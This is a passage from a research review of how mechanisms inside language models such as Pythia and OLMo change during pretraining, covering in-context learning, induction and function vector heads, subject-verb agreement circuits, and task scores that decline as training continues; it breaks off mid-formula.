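The team's test on Pythia 1.4B uses the model's predictions instead of probes. The prompt has the form "All X are Y. All Y are Z. Therefore, all X are", and the score is the probability of Z relative to Y, so chance is 50%. In the ordinary version, all three terms are letters of the alphabet. The structural version replaces only X with an unseen token.

With ordinary letters, accuracy kept improving until it was nearly perfect, but with the unseen token it spiked early and then dropped below chance. The tests covered the untrained model, step 1,000 and every 5,000th step after that, or about every 10 billion tokens. The results are averages of three trials, but all from a single training run.

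A score below chance means that the model favors Y, and memory can't explain this because the letters are arbitrary. Y followed "X are" the first time, and it occurs twice in the prompt while Z occurs once. A model that copies would therefore choose Y, much as the early Pythia models chose "John" over "Mary". So the late model still seems to take its answer from the context, although the answer is wrong, whereas the network in the handwriting task stopped using the context and answered from memory.

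The early peak is also ambiguous, because Z is the last letter in the two premises and a model that favours recent tokens would score above chance without making the inference. Reversing the order of the premises would make Y the more recent letter and so distinguish inference from a preference for recent tokens.

### A lost strategy or an increasingly unusual input

Before training, every embedding is a random vector, so replacing one with another makes no difference. Training then gives the embeddings structure that a new random vector lacks. *Context Staircase* (2026) reports that they first reflect simple statistics of individual tokens and later reflect relations that involve more of the context. Pythia 1.4B represents each token with 2,048 numbers, so the cosine between a random vector and any fixed direction is typically only about 0.02. If the later layers come to depend on a direction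 that all trained embeddings share, a random vector will have almost no component along it. Replacing embeddings with random vectors therefore becomes a harsher test as training proceeds, and a model could fail it without having lost any strategy.

Anand and colleagues examined this in a six-layer BERT-style model trained on an artificial part-of-speech task. The trained embeddings formed separate clusters for nouns and adjectives, far from the random vectors. Structural in-context learning disappeared just as the embeddings began to encode a word's part of speech. Both explanations predict this timing, because the same change makes context redundant and makes random vectors unlike the trained embeddings.

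Active forgetting preserved the ability. This method regularly resets all the embeddings to random values, every 1,000 steps in this model. But it removes both possible causes at once, because the model can't store anything lasting in its embeddings and random vectors never become unusual.

When the embeddings were reset only during the first part of training, the small models memorized frequent words and still handled random vectors almost perfectly, so storing common words in the weights does not by itself displace the ability to use context. In these models, the embeddings of rare words stayed close to their random starting values, so random vectors remained a familiar kind of input. A stronger penalty on large parameters made little or no difference, although it had helped in-context learning persist in the handwriting task.

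The strongest evidence for the unusual-input explanation comes from GPT-2 Large, which initially scored 93.3% on syllogisms with ordinary letters and 2% with an unseen token. The model was trained for another 2,000 steps on Wikipedia sentences, with about 10% of the tokens in each batch replaced by random vectors and the original embeddings restored after every step. Its accuracy rose to 92.7% with the unseen token and barely changed with ordinary letters, at 92.3%. Further training without random vectors left accuracy on unseen tokens far below chance.

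Wikipedia sentences offer little practice in syllogisms, so the model probably already had the procedure and only had to adapt to random vectors. The extra training could still have built a new mechanism. Training only the first layers would help distinguish the two, because those layers could adapt the input but could not easily rebuild the reasoning.

As a direct control, researchers could draw the random vectors from a distribution with the same mean and covariance as the trained embeddings at each checkpoint. If accuracy still fell, the model had lost a strategy, but if it stayed high, the original fall came from unusual input.

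Rare words are a natural version of this control, since their embeddings have received some training. In *Illusion or Algorithm?*, Niu, Dutta and colleagues (2025) tested whether Pythia could continue a repeated sequence of random tokens, and varied how common the tokens were. They estimated frequency from a token's number in the vocabulary, because the tokenizer creates common tokens first. The models began copying common tokens before rare ones, and the gap between the two was widest at about step 1,000. It then narrowed and levelled off around step 20,000 (about 42 billion tokens), but never closed. The models did not learn to copy rare tokens and then lose the ability. This weakens the idea that Pythia gradually stops using context for unfamiliar words, though copying a sequence is easier than completing a syllogism.

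The switched words in the MultiBERT test are the best evidence that in-context learning does fade. These words have ordinary trained embeddings, yet the probe's answers still shifted during pretraining from following a word's position to following its identity. So for part of speech in BERT, memorized information did come to outweigh context. In Pythia, the drop in performance on unseen tokens looks more like a failure to process unfamiliar input.

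### Induction heads and copying

In the simplest form of ordinary in-context learning, the model sees a repeated token and predicts the token that followed it earlier, so after A B … A it predicts B. If a story mentions "Zelmar Quint" and later reaches "Zelmar" again, "Quint" is a good prediction even if the model has never seen the name before. An attention head that does this is called an induction head. At the second "Zelmar", it attends to the token that came after the first one and raises the logit of "Quint". It relies on an earlier head that has already marked "Quint" as the token that follows "Zelmar".

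The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes the best-known account of when these heads form. In the models that Olsson and colleagues studied in 2022, the heads appeared between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens into training. Over the same period, the models became much better at using context, and their training loss curve showed a slight bump.

The timing depends on how developers train the model. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, trained small GPT-2 models with many batch sizes and context lengths and fitted a formula for the step at which induction heads start to form:

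U = e^13.26 / (B^0.37 C^0.62),

where B is the number of sequences in a batch and C is the number of tokens in a sequence. Model size made no significant difference. For Pythia, with B = 1,024 and C = 2,048, the formula gives about step 390, or 0.8 billion tokens.

Pythia's behaviour soon afterwards fits this. Niu and colleagues found that its ability to copy repeated sequences appeared between steps 512 and 1,000. Xu found an attention head in Pythia 1B at step 1,000 that gave the correct earlier token 125 times as much attention as a uniform baseline.

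Once formed, induction heads last as a group. Xu compared Pythia 1B with OLMo 1B and OLMoE, which uses about 1 billion of its 7 billion parameters for each token. Each model had at least three strong induction heads within its first 6 to 23 billion training tokens. The number then stayed flat or fell slightly until training ended, at 300 billion tokens for Pythia and 5.1 trillion for OLMoE. Some heads disappeared along the way, but others replaced them.

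Xu's ablation results suggest that one kind of copying weakened during training. The test sequence consists of random tokens with a single pair, A B, followed later by another A. When Xu removed the early heads that would later lose the induction pattern, Pythia 1B's accuracy at an early checkpoint fell by 10.2 percentage points. Accuracy at that checkpoint must therefore have been at least 10.2% before the removal, but it was about 4–5% at the end of training. OLMoE's results imply a similar drop.

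This doesn't necessarily mean that the model got worse at using context. Most words can be followed by many others, so one earlier occurrence of a word is weak evidence about what comes next. With stronger evidence, the finished model copies almost perfectly. In tests by Niu and colleagues, Pythia 1B predicted the next token correctly 98.6% of the time when ten random tokens in a row matched an earlier passage.

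*A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) reports the same combination in OLMo 2, where the 1B model kept its ability to copy but came to use it more selectively. The prompts contain arbitrary labels, some of which occur twice. The 1B and 7B models copied a repeated label at every checkpoint tested, from 21 billion tokens (1B) and 42 billion (7B) to about 4 trillion. When no label in the prompt was repeated, the 1B model gave a label on 60–73% of prompts at the first three checkpoints but only 3–17% at the last three. These shares are rough because there were only 30 prompts of each kind, but the drop is large.

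### Few-shot performance over Pythia's training

In-context learning usually means more than copying a sequence. In a few-shot prompt, the model sees several solved examples and has to do the same task on a new input. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) measured few-shot accuracy at eight checkpoints of seven Pythia models, from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, with ten examples in each prompt. Accuracy began to rise at about the time induction heads appeared and kept rising gradually through the rest of training.

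Niu and colleagues found a similar pattern on one of their harder tasks, translating common words between English and other European languages. Scores kept increasing late into training, with no sudden improvement between steps 512 and 1,000.

Neither result shows that the models relied on context as much as before. A model that learns more German vocabulary will translate better even if it relies no more on the examples. Another task avoids this problem by using context that contradicts memorized facts. The prompt describes a hypothetical in which Canada and Germany switch capitals and says that Canada's capital is Berlin, and the model has to answer that Germany's is Ottawa. Performance fluctuated a great deal, whereas it should have declined steadily if memorized facts were displacing in-context learning.

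On the ordinary tasks, Pythia shows no sign of the decline seen in the handwriting experiments. One likely reason is that pretraining text isn't repetitive enough for memory to make most contexts redundant. Architecture may also matter. In two-layer networks without MLPs, Singh and colleagues could reproduce the rise and fall only with learned absolute position embeddings, which give each position its own trained vector. Pythia and OLMo use rotary embeddings, which encode relative distance.

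### From induction heads to function vector heads

Few-shot performance can keep improving while the components that produce it change. Yin and Steinhardt compare induction heads with function vector heads, whose output represents the task shown in the examples. If a prompt pairs "hot" with "cold" and "tall" with "short", a function vector head produces a vector that means roughly "give the opposite". Adding this vector to the model's internal state on another prompt can make the model give opposites even when that prompt has no useful examples.

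To find these heads, the researchers average each head's output over many prompts for one task. They then shuffle the answers in other prompts, so that the examples no longer demonstrate the task, and replace the head's output with the average. The head's function vector score is the resulting rise in the probability of the correct answer. Its induction score is the share of attention it gives to the correct earlier token in a repeated random sequence.

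In the finished models, removing function vector heads reduced few-shot accuracy much more than removing induction heads, and the difference grew with model size. Because heads' induction and function vector scores are correlated, the researchers also removed induction heads while keeping those with the highest function vector scores. In models with more than 1 billion parameters, this reduced accuracy about as little as removing random heads. Induction heads mattered more for a different measure, how much loss falls between the 50th and 500th tokens of a text. Olsson and colleagues had used a measure of this kind, which largely explains why they attributed in-context learning mainly to induction heads.

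Induction scores rose sharply at about step 1,000 and then levelled off or declined slightly. Function vector scores began to rise only around step 16,000 (about 34 billion tokens) and increased until the end of training. Many of the strongest function vector heads had high induction scores early on, but these scores fell as their function vector scores rose. No head changed in the opposite direction. Yin and Steinhardt conclude that some function vector heads develop from induction heads, and speculate that induction, the simpler mechanism, helps the model learn the more complex function vector mechanism.

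The curves show heads whose scores change in this way, but they are weaker evidence that one mechanism turns into the other. The researchers followed the top 2% of heads, about 20 in the 6.9B model and only two or three in the 1B model. Many other heads show some induction early in training. In Pythia 1B, Xu counted 33 of 128 heads above the noise level at step 5,000. A fair test would be whether future function vector heads had higher early induction scores than other heads in the same layers.

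The one-way direction is also less surprising because function vector scores were low in every head until about step 16,000, so hardly any head could have started as a function vector head and later become an induction head. The low early scores might be partly due to how the score is measured. A head can raise the probability of the correct answer only if the rest of the model can use its output, so a head might represent the task before its score rises.

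A falling induction score also does not prove that the head stopped copying. Yin and Steinhardt consider that such heads may combine induction with another function and divide their attention between the two. They think this is less likely because function vector heads that do little induction are also important for few-shot accuracy, but that argument concerns different heads from the ones that changed.

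The published experiments removed heads only from the finished models. The most useful missing experiment is to remove the same heads at earlier checkpoints. Few-shot accuracy improved from about step 1,000, long before function vector scores rose, so something else must have supported it at first. If removing induction heads sharply reduced accuracy at step 5,000 but not at the end of training, then one in-context solution would have displaced another.

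### Copying an example and applying a definition

*From Copying to Composition* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing such a replacement, because it uses prompts where two ways of using the context lead to different answers. The prompts define endings for made-up words. In one prompt, "big" adds "-or", "one" adds "-um" and "many" adds "-nak". The model is given "zud-or-um" as the form for one big "zud" and has to produce the form for many big "wug". Applying the definitions gives "wug-or-nak", while copying the ending of the closest example gives "wug-or-um".

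The researchers blocked attention from the answer position to particular tokens to find out which part of the prompt controlled the answer. In early checkpoints of OLMo 2 7B, blocking the ending in the closest example changed the model's preference most. Between 336 and 630 billion training tokens, blocking the requested word, "many", began to have a larger effect. The model's accuracy at choosing among four forms rose above chance only at about 1.5 trillion tokens, and it could write the right form itself at about 3.6 trillion.

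This is a change from a fast in-context solution to a slower and more general one, but the reversal is in the relative influence of the example and the requested word. The requested word's effect could overtake the example's by growing, with no loss of copying. In SmolLM3, another model with public checkpoints, the example regained influence after the switch. Many models never made the change. Of 16 checkpoint series, only four finished clearly above chance, and the finished Pythia 12B still preferred the copied ending.

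Copying does not seem to prevent the model from learning the better solution, either. The researchers continued training a 360-million-parameter model with a penalty that almost stopped ten copying heads from attending to the closest example's ending, but the model still could not produce the correct form. When they instead added synthetic documents that defined endings and then used them, the model learned to produce the correct form on most prompts.

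### Reversed labels

The nearest equivalent of the handwriting task's swapped labels is a few-shot prompt whose examples label positive reviews negative and negative reviews positive. A model will reverse its answers if it follows the examples rather than relying on memory. In *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026) used such prompts on eight datasets with checkpoints from two open model families, Olmo 3 and Apertus.

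The models repeatedly switched between following the examples and relying on memory, even after trillions of tokens, and neither solution steadily replaced the other. On IMDB film reviews, the small models consistently used the usual labels, while the large ones often adopted the reversed labels. Scores were stable throughout when the labels were correct, so ordinary few-shot tests would not have revealed the switching.

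Accuracy changed just as abruptly on tests in which a simple pattern in the prompt conflicts with the actual task. In one test, the answers to a series of sums are 1, 2, 3 and so on, until the final sum breaks the sequence. Olmo 3 32B solved the final sum 81% of the time at 2.17 trillion tokens, 0% at 2.19 trillion, and 81.7% at 2.21 trillion. One more training step hardly changed the model's answers on such tests, and averaging the parameters of five checkpoints reduced the swings but did not remove them.

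Wen and colleagues suggest that the solutions compete for limited capacity and that recent training data determines which one the model uses. In a small experiment, they continued training a 32B checkpoint on data selected to favour either the pattern or the calculation, and its behaviour settled in the intended direction. Whatever causes the switches, a solution that returns at full strength within 20 billion tokens probably remained in the network throughout.

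## Subject–verb agreement: new attention heads under steady accuracy

Olmo 3's switches were visible in its scores because the competing solutions gave different answers. Scores reveal much less in subject–verb agreement, where Pythia models learn the task early and remain accurate while the attention heads and neurons that produce their answers keep changing. In *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026) tracked these changes in Pythia 1B and in ten runs of Pythia 410M.

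### The task and the measures

An English verb has to match its subject in number, as in "The key to the cabinet is" and "The keys to the cabinet are". The noun closest to the verb, "cabinet", is a distractor. To choose the right verb, a model has to determine whether the subject is singular or plural, move that information to the last word before the verb, which only attention heads can do, and make the matching form more probable.

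The researchers built pairs of sentence openings that differ only in whether the subject is singular or plural, such as "The guard near the doctors" and "The guards near the doctors". A model gets a pair right only if it prefers the correct verb form after both. A model that always prefers the singular verb therefore scores 0%. If each opening counted separately, it would score 50%, the same as guessing.

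They measured the strength of a preference with the agreement gap, G. It is the average, over many sentences, of a log ratio such as log[P(is)/P(are)] for "The key to the cabinet". In the finished Pythia 1B, the gap is 3.48, so the right verb is typically about 32 times as probable as the wrong one. For the paired sentences, the same quantity is −3.48.

Two interventions show how much a component contributes. Necessity is the share of the gap that disappears when the researchers replace the component's output with its average over many sentences:

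necessity = (G − G_avg) / G.

For sufficiency, they replace the component's output with its output on the paired sentence and measure how far the preference moves towards that sentence's verb:

sufficiency = (G − G_swap) / (G − G_pair).

In the finished Pythia 1B, averaging the output of one attention head reduces the gap from 3.48 to 1.15, so the head's necessity is 67%. Swapping its output moves the gap to −1.25, 68% of the way from 3.48 to −3.48.

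### From always singular to almost always right

At steps 256 and 512 (about 0.5 and 1.1 billion tokens), the models preferred the singular verb whatever the subject, and all got less than 2% of the pairs right. By step 2,000 (4.2 billion tokens), the 410M runs had a median accuracy of 96.9% (range 88.5% to 100%), and Pythia 1B reached 99.0%.

The early preference probably comes from word frequency. "Is" and "was" are more common in English than "are" and "were", and Wang, Mallinar and colleagues found that Pythia 410M's predictions were closest to plain word frequencies at step 256. The models may already have encoded the information needed for agreement. He, Shen and colleagues found that a probe could recover it almost perfectly from Pythia 6.9B at step 512, when the model's own predictions were at or below chance. The lag lasted only one checkpoint for simple sentences and those with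 a prepositional phrase, where predictions had improved by step 1,000, the next one tested.

The model's solution changes, because it first chooses a verb regardless of the subject and later chooses one based on the subject. It is unclear whether training removed the early preference for singular verbs or added a correction for plural subjects, as with word frequency and bigrams. In the finished Pythia 1B, the gap in favour of the correct verb is 3.61 for singular subjects and 3.35 for plural ones. A constant singular preference of 0.13 would explain the difference, so little of the early preference remains in the output.

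### Fewer neurons and a different leading head

After step 2,000, the circuit shrank. To measure its size, Yao and colleagues ranked the MLP neurons at the subject by estimated contribution, then counted how many top-ranked neurons it took for necessity and sufficiency to reach 50%. They also scored each attention head at the last word before the verb, using the lower of its necessity and sufficiency. The table shows the results for Pythia 1B, whose 16 layers are numbered 0 to 15.

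| Step | Neurons needed at the subject | Layer 15, head 7 | Layer 15, head 2 | Layer 13, head 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 555 | 49.4% | 30.7% | below 3.5% |
| 5,000 | 83 | 51.2% | 24.2% | 11.5% |
| 8,000 | 42 | 42.8% | 18.0% | 21.6% |
| 18,000 | 21 | 24.5% | 15.1% | 41.1% |
| 50,000 | 41 | 8.5% | 13.9% | 54.9% |
| 143,000 | 31 | 3.9% | 14.2% | 67.1% |

Two heads in the last layer carried most of the information early on, but by step 18,000 (about 38 billion tokens) a head in layer 13 was the most important. The neuron counts are estimates, because the team tested only powers of two and interpolated between them. The small rises and falls after step 18,000 may therefore mean little, but the drop from 555 neurons is far too large to come from interpolation.

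The neurons at the subject changed much less than the heads. All 21 neurons in the set at step 18,000 were already in the set at step 8,000, and 18 of them were still in the final one. But the route from these neurons to the verb changed. To trace it, the researchers altered one neuron and measured the effect on the model's preference, then repeated this while holding a head's input from that neuron's position fixed. Any effect that disappeared must have passed through that head. Early in training, the leading neurons acted mainly through head 7 of layer 15. They then acted through both that head and the layer-13 head for a time, and by the end most acted through the layer-13 head.

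The 410M runs varied more. Two of the ten, seeds 3 and 4, had sudden spikes in their loss, and van der Wal and colleagues had already identified them as outliers. In the other eight, the number of neurons needed fell from 345–766 at step 2,000 to 6–58 at the end. In seeds 2 and 9, however, the final number was higher than at step 50,000, having roughly doubled in one and risen by more than half in the other. The leading head changed between step 2,000 and the end in six of the ten runs, including both outliers. No run kept the same top three heads.

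The outlier seeds also lost their leading neurons. In seed 3, the 12 neurons needed at step 50,000 and the 30 needed at the end had none in common, although the loss spike hardly affected agreement. Late in training, seed 4 lost much of its ability to do the task and then relearned it. At the end it needed 255 neurons, only one of which was among the 35 it had needed at step 50,000. Yao and colleagues suggest that its circuit had no time to shrink again.

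Attention heads can keep their roles even when the training data changes. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) describes a 124-million-parameter model that kept the same five induction heads throughout a second stage of training on a different web corpus. Training on a different mixture can still alter a circuit, as *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) reports for annealing in OLMo 2 1B.

### The final circuit in Pythia 1B

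The team extracted a circuit of 18 neurons and one attention head from the finished Pythia 1B. Ten neurons at the subject, in layers 1 to 12, respond strongly to plural nouns and hardly at all to singular nouns or other words. Head 7 of layer 13 carries this information to the last word, where eight neurons in layers 14 and 15 adjust the probabilities of the verb forms. Three of these favour the correct form, and five work against it. Averaging the outputs of those five increases the gap between the correct and incorrect forms by about 25%.

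The circuit has a necessity of 78% and a sufficiency of 83%. It also works on sentences with relative clauses and on natural sentences from Wikipedia, where its necessity is 73% and its sufficiency 82%. Its sufficiency falls to 42% when an adverb comes before the verb, as in "The guard near the doctors often". The model still strongly prefers the right verb in these sentences, so it must rely partly on components outside the circuit.

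Yao and colleagues don't present this circuit as the model's complete mechanism for agreement. They chose some of the candidate neurons by hand, pruned three of the original 21, and excluded the first layer's MLP because removing it damaged the model's predictions in general. Head 2 of layer 15 also still carries some of the information. The circuit's small size is good evidence that agreement became concentrated in a few components, but it doesn't show that the model uses only these 18 neurons and one head.

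### Why accuracy misses the change

A model's preference for one verb combines the effects of many components. For example, one head might initially add 3 to the log-probability ratio while another adds nothing. If they later add 0.5 and 2.5, the ratio is still 3, but most of it now comes from the second head. Accuracy is even less sensitive to such changes because it depends only on which verb is more probable. In Pythia 1B, the score of the first leading head fell from 51% to 4%, while the agreement gap rose slightly from 3.21 at step 2,000 to 3.48 at the end of training.

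The name task has a similar history in Pythia 160M. In *The price of knowing how a network computes*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) replaced the outputs of chosen attention heads with those from a prompt that had a different answer. They looked for the smallest set of heads that changed the model's answer on more than 90% of prompts. In one run, accuracy stayed between 94% and 100% from step 20,000 to the end, while the share of prompts on which replacing the best single head changed the answer fell from a peak of 93% to 29%. The smallest set they found grew from one head to five.

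"Early Solutions That Are Later Displaced" compares successive checkpoints whose accuracy differed by less than two percentage points, across four tasks and ten runs. In 106 of 161 comparisons, the size of the smallest set of heads changed at one or more of three thresholds. This count overstates how often the mechanism changed substantially, because a head that goes from 90.1% to 89.9% also changes the size. The fall from 93% to 29% is much stronger evidence of change. For agreement, the search found sets of two to four heads at the end of training, so the single dominant head in Pythia 1B is not typical of every model.

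### The small late fall

Accuracy did not stay perfectly steady. Pythia 1B fell from 99.0% at step 2,000 to 94.8% at the end, and the median of the 410M runs fell from 96.9% to 91.7%. On the 192 test pairs, Pythia 1B's errors rose from 2 to 10. The average gap grew over the same period, so the model became more confident overall despite the extra errors.

The finished Pythia 1B made errors only where the subject and the distractor differ in number. In "The guard near the doctors", for example, the plural "doctors" can make a plural verb more likely. People make the same mistake, which linguists call agreement attraction. The researchers call the decline "somewhat mysterious" and offer attraction only as a possible explanation.

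A problem of this kind affects only some sentences, so an average over all of them can hide it. *Disaggregation Reveals Hidden Training Dynamics* (2025) therefore tracks agreement separately for different sentence types during training and compares the results with overall accuracy.

The change of heads might have caused the decline, but the timing alone doesn't prove it. If accuracy fell as much in the four ordinary 410M runs that kept their leading head as in the runs where it changed, the change would be an unlikely cause. Tigges and colleagues also saw performance on agreement fall late in training, but only in Pythia 70M, the smallest model they tested.

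### When the algorithm stays the same

A model can keep the same algorithm, or series of steps for solving a task, while the components that carry it out change. Tigges and colleagues found several such changes in Pythia 160M. One involved successor heads, which raise the probability of the next item in a sequence, such as "Friday" after "Thursday". The main successor head, in layer 5, lost this behaviour towards the end of training, just as a head in layer 11 began to show more of it.

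To test whether the algorithm had also changed, the researchers divided the finished model's solution to the name task into three steps. Some heads detect the repeated name, others use this information to direct attention to the correct name, and others copy the correct name or suppress the repeated one. At each checkpoint, the researchers measured how much of the effect at each step came from heads with the expected role. The shares were generally above 50%, and above 70% for the final step. They stayed fairly level after the circuit had formed, even when individual heads changed roles.

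This is good evidence that the broad algorithm persisted, but the measure could miss a change within a step. The final share combines copying and suppression, so it could stay the same even if the model came to rely more on one and less on the other. Tigges and colleagues ran this test only on the name task. For subject–verb agreement, they traced the circuit's components but did not check whether its algorithm stayed the same.

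*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) offers another way to compare algorithms. One of its tasks is to decide whether a list contains each of the numbers from 1 to 10 exactly once. A network can do this correctly by sorting the list and checking the result, or by counting and looking for duplicates. Sun and Toneva built transformers that use each method and generated many variants with different architectures and parameters. Their test compares the internal vectors of two models with those of other variants that use the same methods. The score is high if these comparisons don't distinguish the two models. It averaged 0.43 among the different sorting methods and 0.01 between sorting and counting.

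By this test, Pythia models of different sizes were similar to one another on the name task but different from most GPT-2 models. Applying the test to Pythia 1B at steps 2,000 and 143,000 could help show whether the agreement algorithm had changed. The answer would still depend on how detailed a description of the algorithm one uses. Both checkpoints fit the description "find the subject's number and choose the matching verb," but they might not fit the same list of intermediate steps.

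### When the new head does something else

A study of ambiguous words shows why we can't assume that a new head does the old one's job. "Lamb" means food in "She liked the marinated lamb" and an animal in "She liked the friendly lamb". Rivière and Trott (2025), in *Start Making Sense(s)*, measured the distance between Pythia's vectors for such a word in two different sentences and tested how well it predicted people's ratings of how related the two meanings were.

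In Pythia 14M, two heads in layer 3 came to attend from "lamb" to the preceding adjective. Disabling head 1's learned attention pattern hurt performance most early in training, while disabling head 2's pattern hurt it later. Rivière and Trott call this "passing the baton".

The two heads behave differently when other words separate the adjective from the noun. In "friendly sort of lamb", head 1 still attends to "friendly", while head 2 attends mainly to "of", the word just before "lamb". In the original sentences, both heads attend to the adjective. So the model seems to have come to depend on a head with a cruder rule, which works only when the adjective comes immediately before the noun.

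The evidence that this rule affects the model's performance is incomplete, because Rivière and Trott had human ratings only for the original sentences. The model also performs poorly, explaining about 15% of the variation in the ratings at the end of training. In Pythia 410M, disabling the selected heads had very little effect, perhaps because other heads do similar work. In nine further runs of the 14M model, attention to the adjective developed at about the same time, but the strongest head was in layer 3 in roughly half of them and in layer 4 in the rest.

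### Whether a new component means a new solution

Replacing a component displaces a solution only if the model then solves the task in a different way. The move from always choosing the singular to matching the verb to the subject is therefore a change of solution. Nobody has shown that the later change of heads in Pythia 1B is also a change of solution, since the old and new heads both carry the subject's number to the verb. The case is stronger for the ambiguous-word heads because they follow different rules, but nobody has shown that the model's performance on moved adjectives changes accordingly.

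Yao and colleagues compare the shrinking circuit to grokking, where generalization follows memorization. The resemblance is limited because a network that has only memorized fails on new examples, whereas Pythia 1B already got 99.0% of the agreement pairs right at step 2,000. The researchers hypothesize that the early, diffuse circuit acts as a scaffold for the specialized one. The neurons at the subject persist, which supports this hypothesis, but the researchers do not settle why the circuit shrinks and the heads change.

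Two details suggest that the later route differs from the earlier one. At step 2,000, head 7 of layer 15 got its information almost entirely from the subject. By the end, the layer-13 head also read the subject's number from the preposition, though this effect was about half as strong as that of reading it from the subject. An earlier component must have copied the number to the preposition, which adds a step. The new head is also two layers earlier, so the MLPs in layers 14 and 15 can process its output before the model predicts a verb.

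These differences matter for displacement if they change how the model handles some sentences. The existing measures can't show whether they do, because both sentences in a pair have the same distractor, so the measures detect the subject's number but not the distractor's, even if the head carries both. A better test would keep the subject fixed, change "doctor" to "doctors", and swap only the leading head's output between the two sentences, at step 2,000 and again at step 143,000. If only the later head made the model favour the verb form that matches the distractor, the two heads would be using different information, which might also explain the late errors.

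## Task scores that dip or decline as pretraining continues

The late fall in agreement accuracy is one of many cases in which a model gets worse at a task while its loss keeps improving. Dahiya and Blondin traced the components responsible for the name-copying dip, but nobody has done the same for most other cases. Researchers have only the scores for these, and a score that changes direction has at least three possible explanations.

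The model may start with a heuristic that gives wrong answers on the test and recover when a better solution displaces it. It may instead start with a solution that works, until a bias, such as a tendency to repeat familiar text, outweighs it. Or the default behavior of an untrained or barely trained model may happen to score well on the test, in which case the early score doesn't reflect a solution.

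### Tasks on which Pythia gets worse

Inverse scaling means that larger models do worse on a task than smaller ones. Michaelov and Bergen (2023), in *Emergent Inabilities?*, asked whether a single model can also get worse as it trains. They tested eight sizes of Pythia, each at eight checkpoints between 4 billion and 300 billion tokens, on twelve multiple-choice tasks already known to show inverse scaling. Ten of the tasks had won the Inverse Scaling Prize, a competition to find such tasks, and the other two were versions of the TruthfulQA benchmark.

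Pythia 12B got worse on eight of the twelve tasks. On five of these, larger models declined more steeply. On the other three, only the largest one or two models declined.

Michaelov and Bergen plot the accuracies rather than listing them, and summarize them with a regression on the logarithm of model size, the logarithm of training tokens, and the product of the two. Each entry below is a coefficient divided by its standard error. A negative value in the first two columns means accuracy falls with size or training, and a negative value in the last means larger models do worse as training continues.

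| Task | Model size | Training tokens | Size × tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA, several true answers | −24.72 | −23.89 | −12.02 |
| TruthfulQA, one true answer | −10.90 | −11.45 | −2.97 |
| Memo Trap | −10.05 | −11.34 | −9.71 |
| Pattern Match Suppression | −3.20 | −9.58 | −6.37 |
| Hindsight Neglect | −4.22 | −4.69 | −2.88 |
| Resisting Correction | +5.13 | +5.63 | −1.89 |

These values overstate the certainty. The regression treats the 64 scores for each task as independent, but they come from only eight runs, all trained on the same text in the same order. The proportion of eight out of twelve also doesn't show how common such declines are, since Michaelov and Bergen chose tasks on which they expected trouble. But they cite similar results from a separate family of Anthropic models trained on 400 billion tokens.

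In Memo Trap, the prompt asks for a quote ending in "heavy" and then begins "Absence makes the heart grow". The right answer is "heavy", but the familiar saying ends in "fonder". An early model may succeed only because it has not yet learned the saying. To see how a bias could outweigh a working solution, write the model's preference as

D = B + E,

where D is the log-probability of "heavy" minus that of "fonder". B is the same difference when the prompt contains only the unfinished saying, and E is the change that the instruction causes. Suppose that B is −1 and E is 2 early in training, so D is +1 and the answer is right. If B later falls to −6 while E rises to 4, D is −2 and the answer is wrong, although the instruction now has twice the effect. A falling score is therefore compatible with a growing ability to follow the instruction.

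The early success might not come from following the instruction either. A model that merely copies recent words would also get the item right, because "heavy" appears in the prompt and "fonder" does not. Testing the model on a prompt that mentions "heavy" without asking for it would show whether the early success comes from the instruction or from copying.

TruthfulQA tests whether a model assigns higher probability to true statements than to popular misconceptions. For a question about what to take for a viral infection, the true answer is rest and fluids, and a false one is a full course of antibiotics. In the version with one true answer, the model has to give that answer a higher probability than every false one.

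Small, barely trained models probably score higher than finished ones because they haven't yet learned which misconceptions people repeat, not because they have learned more medicine. The wording of the answers could also matter. An untrained model gives each of about 50,000 tokens nearly the same probability, so every extra token makes an answer about 50,000 times less probable, and the shortest answer is the most probable. The models were well past this stage by 4 billion tokens, but short answers made of common words could still have had an advantage. If the true answers were more often short and made of common words, the early scores would be too high. Scoring the same answers without the question would test this.

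### Retests on newer models

Nobody appears to have run these twelve tasks on OLMo checkpoints. The closest tests come from Wen and colleagues, who studied how Olmo 3 and Apertus switch between following a prompt's examples and relying on memory. In one test, which resembles TruthfulQA, the prompt labels obvious claims true or false, and the model then judges a surprising truth, such as that a day on Mercury lasts longer than its year, or a common misconception. Accuracy rose and fell repeatedly, with no steady decline.

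Another test by Wen and colleagues resembles the prize task Repetitive Algebra but rewards the opposite behaviour, so scores on the two can't be compared directly. In the prize task, most of the example problems have the same answer, the last example has a different one, and the final question goes back to the common answer, so repeating the most frequent answer is correct. In their test, every example has the same answer and the final question has a different one, so repeating it is wrong.

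*Raising Bars, Not Parameters* (2026) evaluates a small Hindi model about every 10 billion tokens. The model's TruthfulQA score fluctuated substantially, while its scores on the reasoning benchmarks ARC and HellaSwag rose consistently. These results don't support the Pythia result, but they don't contradict it, because the decline in Pythia was shallower in smaller models.

*Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (2025) reports that OLMo-1B kept improving on every task evaluated as pretraining continued. A decline appeared only after further training to follow instructions, when the model pretrained on 3 trillion tokens did slightly worse than the one pretrained on 2.3 trillion.

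### A recovering dip in Chinese grammar

Grammar scores more often dip and recover. Liu, Shen and colleagues (2024) built *ZhoBLiMP*, a test of Chinese grammar with 118 sentence types, each with 300 pairs of an acceptable and an unacceptable sentence. A model gets a pair right when it gives the acceptable sentence the higher average log-probability per token, so guessing scores 50%. They trained Pythia-style models of five sizes, from 14 million to 1.4 billion parameters, on 3 billion tokens of Chinese books. Each size had three seeds and each run had 47 checkpoints, for 705 in total.

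On most of the 15 grammatical phenomena, accuracy hardly improved during the first 100 million tokens, then rose sharply and levelled off at around 1 billion. On at least four phenomena, it dropped a little at around 100 million tokens before rising. The plotted scores average all 15 models, so they don't show whether every run dipped. The smooth curves drawn through them are weaker evidence than the scores themselves, because their formula,

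F(n) = P∞ − (P∞ − P₀)e^(−αn^β) + k·F_u((n − n₀)/s), where F_u(x) = −x/(1 + x²),

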